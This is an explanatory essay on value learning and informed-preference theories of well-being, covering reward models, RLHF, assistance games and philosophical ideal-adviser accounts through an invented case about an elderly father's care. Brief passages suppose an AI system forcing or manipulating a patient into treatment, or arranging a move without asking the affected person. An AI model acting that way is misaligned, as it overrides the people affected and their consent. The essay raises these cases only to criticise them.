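# Whose preferences an AI system should serve when preferences, informed advice and reported experience disagree

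## What does it mean for an AI system to serve a person's preferences?

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their behaviour, words or ratings, so that an AI system can act on it. It is part of AI alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Developers use value learning because many goals are hard to write down. A programmer can state the goal of chess in a line, but nobody has stated what makes a good plan for someone's old age in a form that a program could maximise. In most of this work, "what people want" means what they prefer.

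That equation causes few problems when all the evidence about a person agrees. Problems arise when someone wants one thing, a better-informed judge thinks they would want another if they knew more, and reports from people who have lived with each outcome support only one of the two.

### Rankings and numbers

Economists and AI researchers both use "preference" to mean a ranking of outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher, but the ranking doesn't include why they do or how the tea will taste. Theorists usually require the ranking to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the person ranks one higher or ranks them equally, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

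A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. If the function only has to represent a ranking, any numbers in the right order work, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 represent the same preferences over three outcomes. The numbers carry more information when the person also ranks gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average, weighted by probability). Suppose someone prefers a flat by the sea to a flat in town, and the flat in town to a flat by the motorway. If the sea flat has a utility of 1 and the motorway flat 0, and the person is indifferent between getting the town flat for certain and a 70% chance of the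 sea flat with a 30% chance of the motorway flat, then the town flat has a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so the theory gives no way to compare one person's 0.7 with another's.

The outcomes in the ranking can be whole courses that the world might take. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls these "complete futures" and describes human objectives as preferences among lotteries over them. A request therefore gives only a little evidence about the person's ranking. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of that name, Russell gave the example of someone who asks for coffee. They would rather have coffee than not, but they do not want the machine to empty their bank account to get it.

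### From choices back to utilities

An observer has two main sources of evidence about a ranking. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, and a revealed preference is the one that an observer infers from what the person chooses. Both are noisy, because people get tired, misread things and press the wrong button. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the model of noisy choice that AI researchers use most, known as Boltzmann rationality:

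$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta \, U(c))$$

Here $c$ is an option, $U(c)$ is its utility (or its expected utility, where the result is uncertain), and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options have utilities 2 and 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the person picks the better one with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. With $\beta$ at 0 the person picks it half the time, and with $\beta$ at 3 about 95% of the time.

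Value learning runs this calculation backwards. An observer who sees 73 choices out of 100 go one way, and assumes that $\beta$ is 1, infers a utility gap of 1. The choices do not determine the level of the utilities, since utilities of 102 and 101 would produce the same 73%. Nor do they determine $\beta$ and the gap separately, because a gap of 2 with $\beta$ at 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 1 with $\beta$ at 2. The observer would also see 73% if the utilities were reversed and $\beta$ were −1, meaning that the person tends to pick what they rank lower. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such alternatives. The observer therefore needs some assumption about how people go wrong that comes from outside the choices.

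The formula also treats errors as random, but much human error is systematic. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. An observer who assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. The formula avoids this conclusion by attributing the move to chance, but a beginner who falls into the same trap every week does so because they don't know about it.

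### Reward models

The most common way to put this into practice is with a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how strongly people would favour that answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and marked which they preferred, or marked the pair as equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network fitted a reward to these choices using the noisy-choice formula, while a learning algorithm trained the system to collect as much estimated reward as possible. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write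 a reward by hand.

They also adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps the figure at 95%, however large the gap in reward.

Developers of language models took over the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps:

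1. Train a language model that can follow a user's questions.
2. Collect people's judgements between answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on them.
3. Adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

For each pair, step 2 penalises the reward model by $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The $\sigma$ term is the noisy-choice formula with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. Because it depends only on the difference between scores, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.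 Lambert assigns style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify to preference training.

According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular language models. He leaves open whether raters who follow written instructions express those instructions or their own values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labels as judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model therefore estimates which answer a pool of raters would favour when reading the answers. How far that estimate applies to a particular user is an empirical question.

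### Assistance games

Russell starts from the premise that the system should never treat its estimate of the goal as final. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is at first uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot receive exactly the same reward, which is determined by a parameter $\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and updates that distribution as the human acts. If the human likes coffee, the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee, whereas a robot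 that copied the human's goals would be rewarded when it got coffee for itself.

When a human knows that a robot is learning her preferences, she can benefit from teaching it. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which the human makes two office items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is $\theta$ for every paperclip and $1 - \theta$ for every staple. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ very slightly favours staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But suppose the robot starts with no idea of $\theta$ and assumes that anyone who makes two staples simply prefers staples. Its best estimate of $\theta$ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She should therefore give up the 0.02 and make one of each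 so that the robot makes 50 of each, provided that its model of her allows for teaching.

A robot that is uncertain about the goal also benefits from asking permission before it acts. Unlike a system with a fixed objective, it has some reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that its plan was bad.

Assistance games remain much further from everyday products than reward models. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a handful of earlier experiments with about ten or fewer possible human goals, and moves to an environment with roughly 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient procedures for both players to learn over repeated rounds, with a guarantee measured against about 63% of the best achievable reward. The two approaches are closer in theory, though. Christiano and colleagues point out that their own method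 amounts to an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

### Satisfying a preference and feeling satisfied

Neither method guarantees that anyone will feel better. A parent may want a distant child to thrive and never learn whether she does. The parent's days feel the same either way, but the preference is satisfied only if the child thrives. A utility function over complete futures therefore gives the two futures different numbers, while a measure of how the parent feels gives them the same number.

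A system acting for this parent could help the daughter without telling the parent, which would serve the preference but not improve the parent's mood. It could also forge a cheerful letter from her, which would improve the parent's mood without serving the preference. Some people think the feeling, which economists call experienced utility, is the better thing to serve, but it is a different target, and a designer has to know which one the system is aiming at. Ratings can hide the difference because a rater who cannot tell a forged letter from a real one will score the two alike.

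### The user and the affected person

So far, the user, who instructs the AI system, has also been the affected person, who has to live with the decision. Often they are different people. For a medical treatment recommendation, Russell lists the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers as all relevant and all initially unknown.

The basic assistance game includes only one human, so somebody has to choose which person that is. Researchers have built versions with several humans, but Russell still considers it an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual answer as adding the preferences together, though they would rather align systems with the norms of their social role than with preferences. Reward models do something similar to adding preferences, though nobody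 chose this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when raters disagree, fitting a single reward to all of them can act as a hidden rule for weighing people against each other, and that the method contains no theory of whose preferences count.

### Ana and Tomas

This case and its figures are invented. Ana asks an AI system to plan care for her father Tomas, who is 82. Tomas says he wants to stay in his own home. Ana believes he would choose a care residence if he knew what it was like. Surveys seem to support her. Residents report an average satisfaction of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6 for people his age who live alone, and most people who moved into a residence say they would not go back.

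Ana is the user, and her father, Tomas, is the affected person. If the system asked Ana to compare two plans, she would probably pick the one with the residence, and the system would learn something about Ana. Estimating her objective more accurately wouldn't help much more. She presumably wants her father's life to go well, so even a system that knew her preferences perfectly would still have to work out what that means for Tomas.

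Taking Tomas as the human to be served doesn't settle it either, as the noisy-choice formula shows. Suppose the surveys make the system 90% confident that the residence has a utility one unit higher for Tomas than his home, and it gives a 10% probability to his home being better by the same amount. Tomas says "home". With $\beta$ at 1, he would say so 73% of the time if home were better, but also 27% of the time if the residence were. After applying Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, the system is still 77% confident that the residence is better, and it plans the move. With $\beta$ at 3, the same statement lowers that confidence to 31%, and Tomas stays where he is. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for Tomas. If Ana is right, he would also say "home" every time because he doesn't know what the residence is like, so his mistake wouldn't be noise.

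*What is ambitious value learning?* leads to the same difficulty. The essay is about learning a utility function good enough for an AI system to do better by people than they would do for themselves, and its author grants in the comments that this takes a good model of the mistakes people make. Ana has offered the system a model of her father's mistakes. Her claim is about his informed preference, which is what he would prefer if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error.

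In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) sees a danger in accepting such offers. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment for fear of the pain, and stipulates that the treatment would be good for the patient overall. A system built to satisfy preferences might assume that the patient "really wants" the treatment, and then force or manipulate the patient into it. On Wright's Kantian view, the system should first respect the refusal and then help with the fear. Tomas's case is harder to judge, because nobody can stipulate that the residence would be good for him. The surveys provide some evidence, but only from other people.

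The system has what Tomas says he wants, what his daughter believes he would want if he knew more, and what other people report about the two ways of living. Which of these should it follow?

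## Would a better-informed version of the person give better advice?

Ana's argument rests on what her father would prefer if he knew more. Philosophers have worked on that idea since the nineteenth century, mainly to repair the simple desire theory. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) defines this theory as the view that what is good for people is getting what they want. But people often want a thing because they are wrong about it. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a glass that in fact holds poison. People also fail to want things they would like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines having no desire for pineapple, though he would love the taste if he tried it.

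Full-information accounts deal with both mistakes by basing a person's good on what they would want if they knew the facts. In later versions, the hypothetical informed person is an ideal adviser who says what the actual person should want.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every option open to them. Sidgwick, as quoted by Sobel, wanted this forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual". Tomas would therefore need to know how it feels to eat dinner in the residence on an ordinary Tuesday, as well as the fees and the size of the rooms.

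In 1979, Richard Brandt turned this idea into something closer to a test. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) describe his view that a desire is rational if it would survive exposure to all the relevant available information in "an ideally vivid way", and that what is good for a person is the satisfaction of their rational desires. "Available" means within reach of the science and methods of the person's own time. "Vivid" means that the person is alert, gets plenty of detail, does not doubt it, and hears it again if necessary.

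Brandt's test assumes a person with ordinary powers of attention, which limits the desires it can correct. A smoker may hear the facts about smoking every day for a year and still want a cigarette just as much, in which case the desire counts as rational under the test. It is also unclear why the test should be limited to what current science knows, since a drug can harm someone before anyone discovers the harm.

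Peter Railton's version, from 1986, has neither limit. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes the formula from Railton's paper "Facts and Values". An individual's good consists in

- "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", so the verdict concerns the actual person's aims;
- "were he to contemplate his present situation", with the body, habits and income he really has;
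- "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", which keeps Brandt's vividness and drops his restriction to available information;
- "and entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality", where instrumental rationality means choosing effective means to one's ends.

The last condition requires the adviser to be good at pursuing ends, but the formula sets no standard for the ends themselves and does not require the adviser to be kind.

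### Why the informed self gives advice

Telling a person to want whatever their informed self wants for itself would be simpler but fails, as the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author show in an essay on the forum LessWrong. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no desire to look them up.

A person and her better-informed version may differ in more than knowledge. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) discusses a squash player so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to hit her opponent with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent, so her rational version advises her to leave the court and calm down. Tubert distinguishes the exemplar model, in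 which a person should do what her rational self would do, from the adviser model, in which she should do what her rational self would advise.

The adviser therefore has to take some of the actual person's psychology as given, but not all of it, or the desire to drink the poison would stay too. Tubert, writing about reasons for action, distinguishes between desires that depend on other desires through reasoning and desires that do not. A person may want to take the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. If that belief is false, the desire to take the bus should disappear. The adviser can correct desires of that kind but must hold the underlying ones fixed.

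Suppose Tomas wants to stay at home because he likes to cook for himself and believes that residents can't. He would still like to cook, but if the residence has kitchens, an adviser may well recommend moving there. Suppose instead that he simply wants to live out his life in the house where he raised Ana. Whether the residence has kitchens is then irrelevant. Ana says that her father doesn't know what the residence is like. She may be right in both cases, but his not knowing undermines his preference only in the first.

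### The argument and its two intuitions

Loeb traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions, one about motivation and the other about knowledge. With two further steps they lead to Railton's view:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what moves that person.
2. A person's motives improve as the person becomes better informed.
3. Stopping short of full information would leave some mistakes uncorrected.
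4. What a fully informed person wants for themselves may not suit the less informed person they actually are.
5. So a person's good is what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want.

The first premise explains why the theory does not simply defer to experts. A geriatrician may know more than Tomas about what prolongs life, but if a longer life spent playing bingo doesn't appeal to him however well he understands it, it is hard to see how it would be good *for him*. Loeb illustrates the second premise with someone who wants to see a man hanged, then loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused, which seems like progress.

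In the examples of the glass and the attorney, though, the underlying aim stays the same, and the person only learns what would satisfy it. The thirsty person still wants water, and the angry one presumably still wants the guilty man punished. Whenever the adviser's aims differ from the person's own, Railton's formula needs the further claim that information also improves a person's basic aims.

Loeb also argues that a full-information theory can accommodate one of his two intuitions but not both. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Brandt's version respects the first intuition, because it depends on how the actual person would respond, but it leaves out facts that the person could not take in. Railton's version includes all the facts, but it then counts the desires of a "souped-up" self. Several of the objections below start from the point that the more an adviser knows, the less they resemble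 the person who needs the advice.

### Advisers who disagree

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. One of his objections, which crazy88 and the co-author discuss, is that what a person cares about changes over time. Fully informed versions of Tomas at 60, 70 and 82 may give conflicting advice.

Picking one better-informed version of the person looks arbitrary, and nobody has shown that all the versions would agree. The LessWrong essay therefore takes up a proposal inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which many versions of the person form a parliament. These versions develop from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote on the options and trade with one another.

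Voting does not always produce an answer. Suppose the choice is between home, the residence and a room in Ana's house, and the three versions of Tomas rank them as follows:

| Version of Tomas | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| From age 60 | Home | Residence | Ana's house |
| From age 70 | Residence | Ana's house | Home |
| From age 82 | Ana's house | Home | Residence |

Home beats the residence by two votes to one, the residence beats Ana's house by two to one, and Ana's house beats home by two to one. Trading could break the circle if one version cared much more than the others, but that requires a common scale for how much each version cares. crazy88 and the co-author note that comparing one person's numbers at different times raises the same difficulty as comparing two people's. So the parliament is a procedure for reaching a decision, but whoever designs its rules also decides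 some of the disagreements.

### An adviser who looks down on the life

Sobel also worried that an adviser who knew what it was like to live every possible life might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. He compared how the adviser would see an ordinary life to how people might see their own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. They might judge it by how far it fell short of their earlier life and miss what was good in it. An adviser for Tomas who vividly remembers being 40, with good knees and many friends, might dismiss both of the lives open to him at 82.

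Shemmer points out that an obvious reply, requiring the adviser to wish the actual person well, makes the theory circular. Benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. He finds the same problem in the suggestion that the adviser should recommend what she wants for herself, minus whatever the actual person wouldn't enjoy. An adviser with a trained palate would then not recommend expensive wine to someone without one. That seems right, but only because she is already using an idea of what is good for that person.

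Shemmer's constraint, which avoids the word "benevolent", is that advice counts only if the adviser could in principle justify it to someone the actual person reasonably trusts. That would probably exclude an adviser whose only complaint is that Tomas's life looks small beside other lives. But Shemmer argues that even with such constraints, the best interpretation of Railton's formula doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being. crazy88 and the co-author admit that the parliament may not help either, because its members could all share the bias.

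### Whether the verdict has authority

Someone told what their informed self wants for them may reply that this self is a stranger. Rosati (1995) bases an objection on this reply in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She starts from the first premise, that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and argues that a full-information account can break that connection.

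Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her better-informed self would need empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. The woman has no empathy, so she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to. Murphy (1999) compares the objection to a familiar objection to John Rawls's theory of justice, that agreements between imaginary people don't bind real ones.

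Sobel's 2009 paper gives a good answer for many cases. People who arrive in a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and they don't feel that the advice comes from an alien set of desires. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits them, whether or not they want it now. Sobel's answer works because the visitor's tastes stay the same as they learn more, whereas in Rosati's kind of case, acquiring the information changes the person's tastes.

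Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) narrows the gap by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were more considerate, the empathetic adviser appeals to something she already cares about. If she has no such wish, the objection stands. Rosati does not require the adviser to be the same person in the ordinary sense. Shemmer quotes her as accepting the adviser's authority if the informed standpoint "speaks to those concerns" that led the person to seek it.

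Another response is to give up the third premise and require less than full information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025) develops a view of this kind in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He defends only informed preferences, and lets the amount of information required vary with the person and the choice. This keeps the adviser recognisable, but somebody has to say how much information is enough.

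### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch raised a problem that would remain even if everyone recognised their adviser. As Sobel reports it, Enoch compares informing a desire with putting a fresh battery in a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, the reading would be right whatever the state of the battery.

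If desires make things good, an ignorant desire should do so as well as an informed one, and there is no obvious reason to inform it. If informing desires instead makes them more accurate, there must already be facts about what is good for them to match, and those facts don't come from the desires. Enoch thinks that defenders of informed desires start with actual desires, notice that this leads to implausible conclusions about what is good, and add information to fix the theory.

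Sobel attacked full-information accounts in 1994 but later defended them. He argues that the information is about what the options are like, which is a matter of fact even if their value is not. To find someone's favourite ice cream, he says, careful testers would clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. They don't need to know which flavour ought to win to make sure that the taster is responding to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste. For Sobel, a desire based on a false picture of an option is likewise a desire for the option as imagined.

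This partly answers Enoch. It gives someone who believes that desires make things good a reason to want accurate desires about residences and homes. It does not justify making the adviser calmer, more empathetic or more consistent than the actual person, since those changes alter the person rather than what the person knows about the options. The answer also depends on an accurate forecast being possible, which Sobel's earlier paper gives reason to doubt (see the next section).

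### Many ways to idealise

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there is no single informed self to consult. He first imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written into its program. An engineer could make the robot far more intelligent and check that the goal was still there. Carlsmith assumes that people's values are not written down anywhere in this way. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and idealising them is supposed to produce coherent values, so nobody can check the process against values established beforehand.

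The choice of process then matters a great deal. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether becoming informed includes reading it. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. The order of experiences may matter too. If Tomas spent a year in the residence and then a year alone at home, he might end up with different priorities than if he had done the reverse, even though he would have had the same two experiences.

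A much better-informed version of a person may give advice that the person can't understand. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines. They would compute something that this version can't explain to the original Carlsmith, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. The original Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The larger mind may see something precious that he can't, or it may have gone wrong, and he has no independent standard for telling which.

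Carlsmith considers three ways of selecting the right procedure. The first is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but someone could know all the facts and still not know how to settle a conflict between two things they value for their own sake. The second is to use whichever procedure the person now favours. But people are also torn about procedures, and this approach implies that they can't be wrong about which one is right. The third is to use the procedure that the idealised person would favour. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system, and many procedures, including some kinds of brainwashing, would lead the person to endorse them.

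Carlsmith does not conclude that idealising is useless. He thinks most plausible procedures might agree on some things. For example, he doubts that many of his informed selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Where his informed selves disagree, he regards them as "candidate advisors". The actual person has to choose which to trust, and he thinks that choice partly creates the person's values.

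### Acting on extrapolated wishes

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). This is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where those wishes agree. crazy88 and a co-author call the version for one person "personal CEV" and compare it directly with the ideal adviser.

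A comment under their essay describes how this might work. The AI system observes a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. It separates the part of the model that represents the person's ultimate values from the part that represents their beliefs. It then replaces those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. If someone is about to drink bleach because they think it is water, the original model predicts that they will drink it, while the corrected model predicts that they will ask for water.

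The second step is the hard one, because behaviour alone does not show whether a choice reflects a person's values or a mistake. When Tomas says "home", a system could attribute his answer to a basic attachment to his house or to a false belief about residences, and the corrected model would give opposite advice in the two cases. The commenter concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting a coherent set of values from it is not simple.

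To write software that works out what a better-informed Tomas would advise, programmers must choose the age from which to extrapolate him, how much he learns and in what order, and whether he becomes more patient along the way. Carlsmith's argument implies that the facts about Tomas may not settle these choices. A philosopher can leave them open, but software that has to return an answer will contain some setting for each.

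### The adviser as evidence

The two LessWrong authors point out, however, that ideal adviser theories usually define what is good for a person, so one absurd verdict counts against the whole theory. Personal CEV is meant only as a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good for the person, so the adviser can still be worth consulting even if it is sometimes wrong.

Enoch's challenge loses its force under this reading. The adviser's verdict is evidence of what is good for the person, as a watch is evidence of the time, so there is a reason to make the adviser more reliable. But something other than the verdict must then make it correct, and a designer who cannot say what that is will struggle to tell whether the adviser gives good advice. Shemmer's charge of circularity also matters less, because a system can look for a benevolent adviser without defining well-being in terms of benevolence,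 just as a patient can look for a doctor who cares about patients.

Disagreement between advisers becomes a reason for lower confidence. Suppose a system starts out undecided between home and the residence and consults three informed versions of Tomas, each with a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent and all three choose the residence, the system should be about 93% confident in it. If they split two to one in favor of the residence, it should be 70% confident. But the same program would have built all three from one model of Tomas and one set of surveys. If they share all their errors, three votes give no more evidence than one, and even a unanimous choice supports only 70% confidence. Carlsmith's point about procedures also applies to advisers, in that agreement between advisers produced in very different ways is better evidence than agreement between near copies.

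Contempt is still a problem because it can bias the better-informed self's advice, as it can bias a witness's testimony. A system that knows this adviser tends to undervalue modest lives can allow for the bias, but it has to learn about it from another source.

Rosati's objection still applies in a different form, because evidence that a move would be good for Tomas is not his consent to it. The adviser's prediction can be accurate even if Tomas does not recognise himself in it or accept the adviser's authority. But if the system arranged the move because it had calculated that a better-informed Tomas would recommend it, the actual Tomas could fairly object that nobody had asked him.

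The system could ask Ana's father himself. Fumagalli's informed preferences are ones that people can form themselves, so some of the simulation may be unnecessary. Ana could show her father the kitchens, take him to lunch at the residence, and ask him again. He would then be better informed, though one lunch wouldn't be enough for him to know what it is like to live there.

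## Can an adviser know what each possible life is like?

Tomas has only lived at home, but nearly everyone in a care residence has lived both at home and there, and most of them say they would not go back. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that if all or almost all the people who have experienced two pleasures clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. He applied the same test to whole "modes of existence", and let the majority decide when the judges disagreed. He saw no alternative, because even to find out which of two pains is sharper, we have to ask people who have felt both.

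On this test Ana seems to win. The residents know both sides, and her father knows one.

### What the test assumes about its judges

Mill required judges who are "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both options. So they must remember both fairly, and experiencing one must not have changed their taste for the other. A resident who thinks back to living at home may remember the last winter there, after a bad fall, or the house thirty years ago, with the children in it. Neither memory is representative of the life Tomas would have if he stayed at home.

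A change of taste is harder to allow for. Suppose home and the residence suit people equally well, at 7 out of 10, but a year in either place makes it suit them one point better and the other one point worse. Everyone who has moved from home to the residence then rates the residence 8 and home 6, and everyone who has moved the other way reports the reverse. Although all of them have lived in both places, the majority verdict depends on which move is more common, and in old age far more people move into residences than out of them.

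Mill knew that experience can change a judge. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies if people don't use it. He thought some people drift from higher pleasures to lower ones in later life because they have lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones, so their preference doesn't count against the test. But this explanation makes it hard to tell who is qualified to judge. A resident who used to cook every day and no longer misses it may have discovered that cooking mattered less than she thought, or she may have lost the capacity to enjoy it. She would give the same answer to a survey either way. Excluding judges for lost capacity requires some sign of the loss other than their preference, and Mill doesn't provide one.

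Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, found a related fault in Plato. Plato had argued that the sensualist should trust the philosopher, who has tried both sensual and intellectual pleasures and prefers the intellectual ones. Sidgwick asked how anyone could tell that the philosopher's constitution did not make the pleasures of the senses "comparatively feeble" for him. The philosopher could then be right about his own pleasures and still give the sensualist bad advice. Mill's claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied has the same weakness. Mill said the fool disagrees only because he knows one side of the question, but Socrates has never been a fool, so he knows only what simple pleasures are like for himself.

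### Reading about a life and living it

Full-information accounts avoid Sidgwick's problem by making the adviser a version of Tomas himself. That adviser still has to learn what each life is like, and Sobel distinguished two ways of doing so. The adviser could receive accurate reports on each life, as detailed as language allows, or could experience each life first-hand.

Sobel thought that reports were not enough because people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. His later example of a pineapple that he would love but has never tried illustrates this. A description of something sweet, sharp and fibrous would not tell him whether he would love it. A report that he *would* love it is more useful, but somebody has to find that out first, and the obvious way is for him to taste some. A report detailed enough to settle the matter therefore seems to depend on first-hand experience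 anyway.

Suppose, then, that the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers each of them. One is the life of a villager who has never left his valley and is content partly because he has never pictured anything else. An adviser who remembers a lifetime in a capital city can't live that life, because he would live in the valley as someone who has come back from the city. Events shared by several lives would also lose their force. An old friend's death is a shock in the first life, but by the fourth the adviser expects it. There is also no neutral order to take the lives in, and three lives allow six orders while ten allow more than three and a half million. The ice-cream testers in Sobel's later paper could vary the order of the flavours and clean the taster's palate between them, but the adviser can't clear away the memory of one life before starting the next.

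Forgetting is the obvious way to keep one life from affecting how the adviser experiences the next. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, Sobel considered an "amnesia" version the most plausible form of first-hand information. The adviser lives a life, forgets it, lives the next one, and gets all the memories back at the end. The adviser therefore experiences each life as it would really have been.

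The distortion now comes at the end, when the adviser compares the lives. The villager was content but knew no other life. The adviser remembers that contentment alongside the theatres and the traffic, and may find it narrow or envy it. The adviser therefore judges from a point of view that nobody had while living either life. Sobel objects that this point of view may differ so much from the original ones that the adviser can no longer evaluate the lives properly.

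He also worried that the process might drive the adviser insane. Specifying a sane adviser may not solve this, because, as crazy88 and the co-author point out, any adviser similar enough to the actual person to speak for them might be one whom the process would drive insane. A larger and steadier mind could cope, but it would be less like the person. Murphy quotes Sobel as arguing that the limitations which full information removes are fundamental to how people come to value things at all, and compares this to the complaint that the choosers in Rawls's theory of justice are too abstract to choose anything. Tomas may care where he spends his remaining years partly because he has few of them, a limit that an adviser who has lived hundreds of lives doesn't share.

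A defender might say that this asks too much of comparison. Nobody can taste two dishes at the same moment, yet people can easily say that last night's dinner was better than the one before. With a good enough memory, an adviser could recall both lives and say which felt better at the time, without needing to approve of either. That seems right about feelings, but it replaces the question about preference with one about experience. A full-information theory is about what the adviser would want for the actual person, and someone can know that a life felt better and still not want it for anybody.

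The parliament of informed selves from the previous section avoids amnesia because each member lives only one life. But crazy88 and the co-author admit that if some lives can only be evaluated from experience, no member can compare its own life with all the others, and members may overrate or underrate parts of their own lives. A version of Tomas who moved into the residence would vote without knowing how his last years at home would have gone.

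### Lives that need a certain character

All of these versions are attempts to reach what Rosati calls a bird's-eye point of view, from which one person could take in every life they might lead. She doubts that any such standpoint exists, and memory is only part of the reason. Norlin's review explains her argument by contrasting the choice between lives with a choice between licorice and peach ice cream. Whichever flavour a person picks, they keep the tastes they had. But someone who could become either sympathetic or stubbornly obtuse has to decide which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person can't fully appreciate either life without already being the right sort of person for it, because the rewards of sympathy depend on noticing how other people feel and the obtuse person's ease depends on not noticing.

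An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to change character completely from one to the other. Rosati concludes that such an adviser would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference between them.

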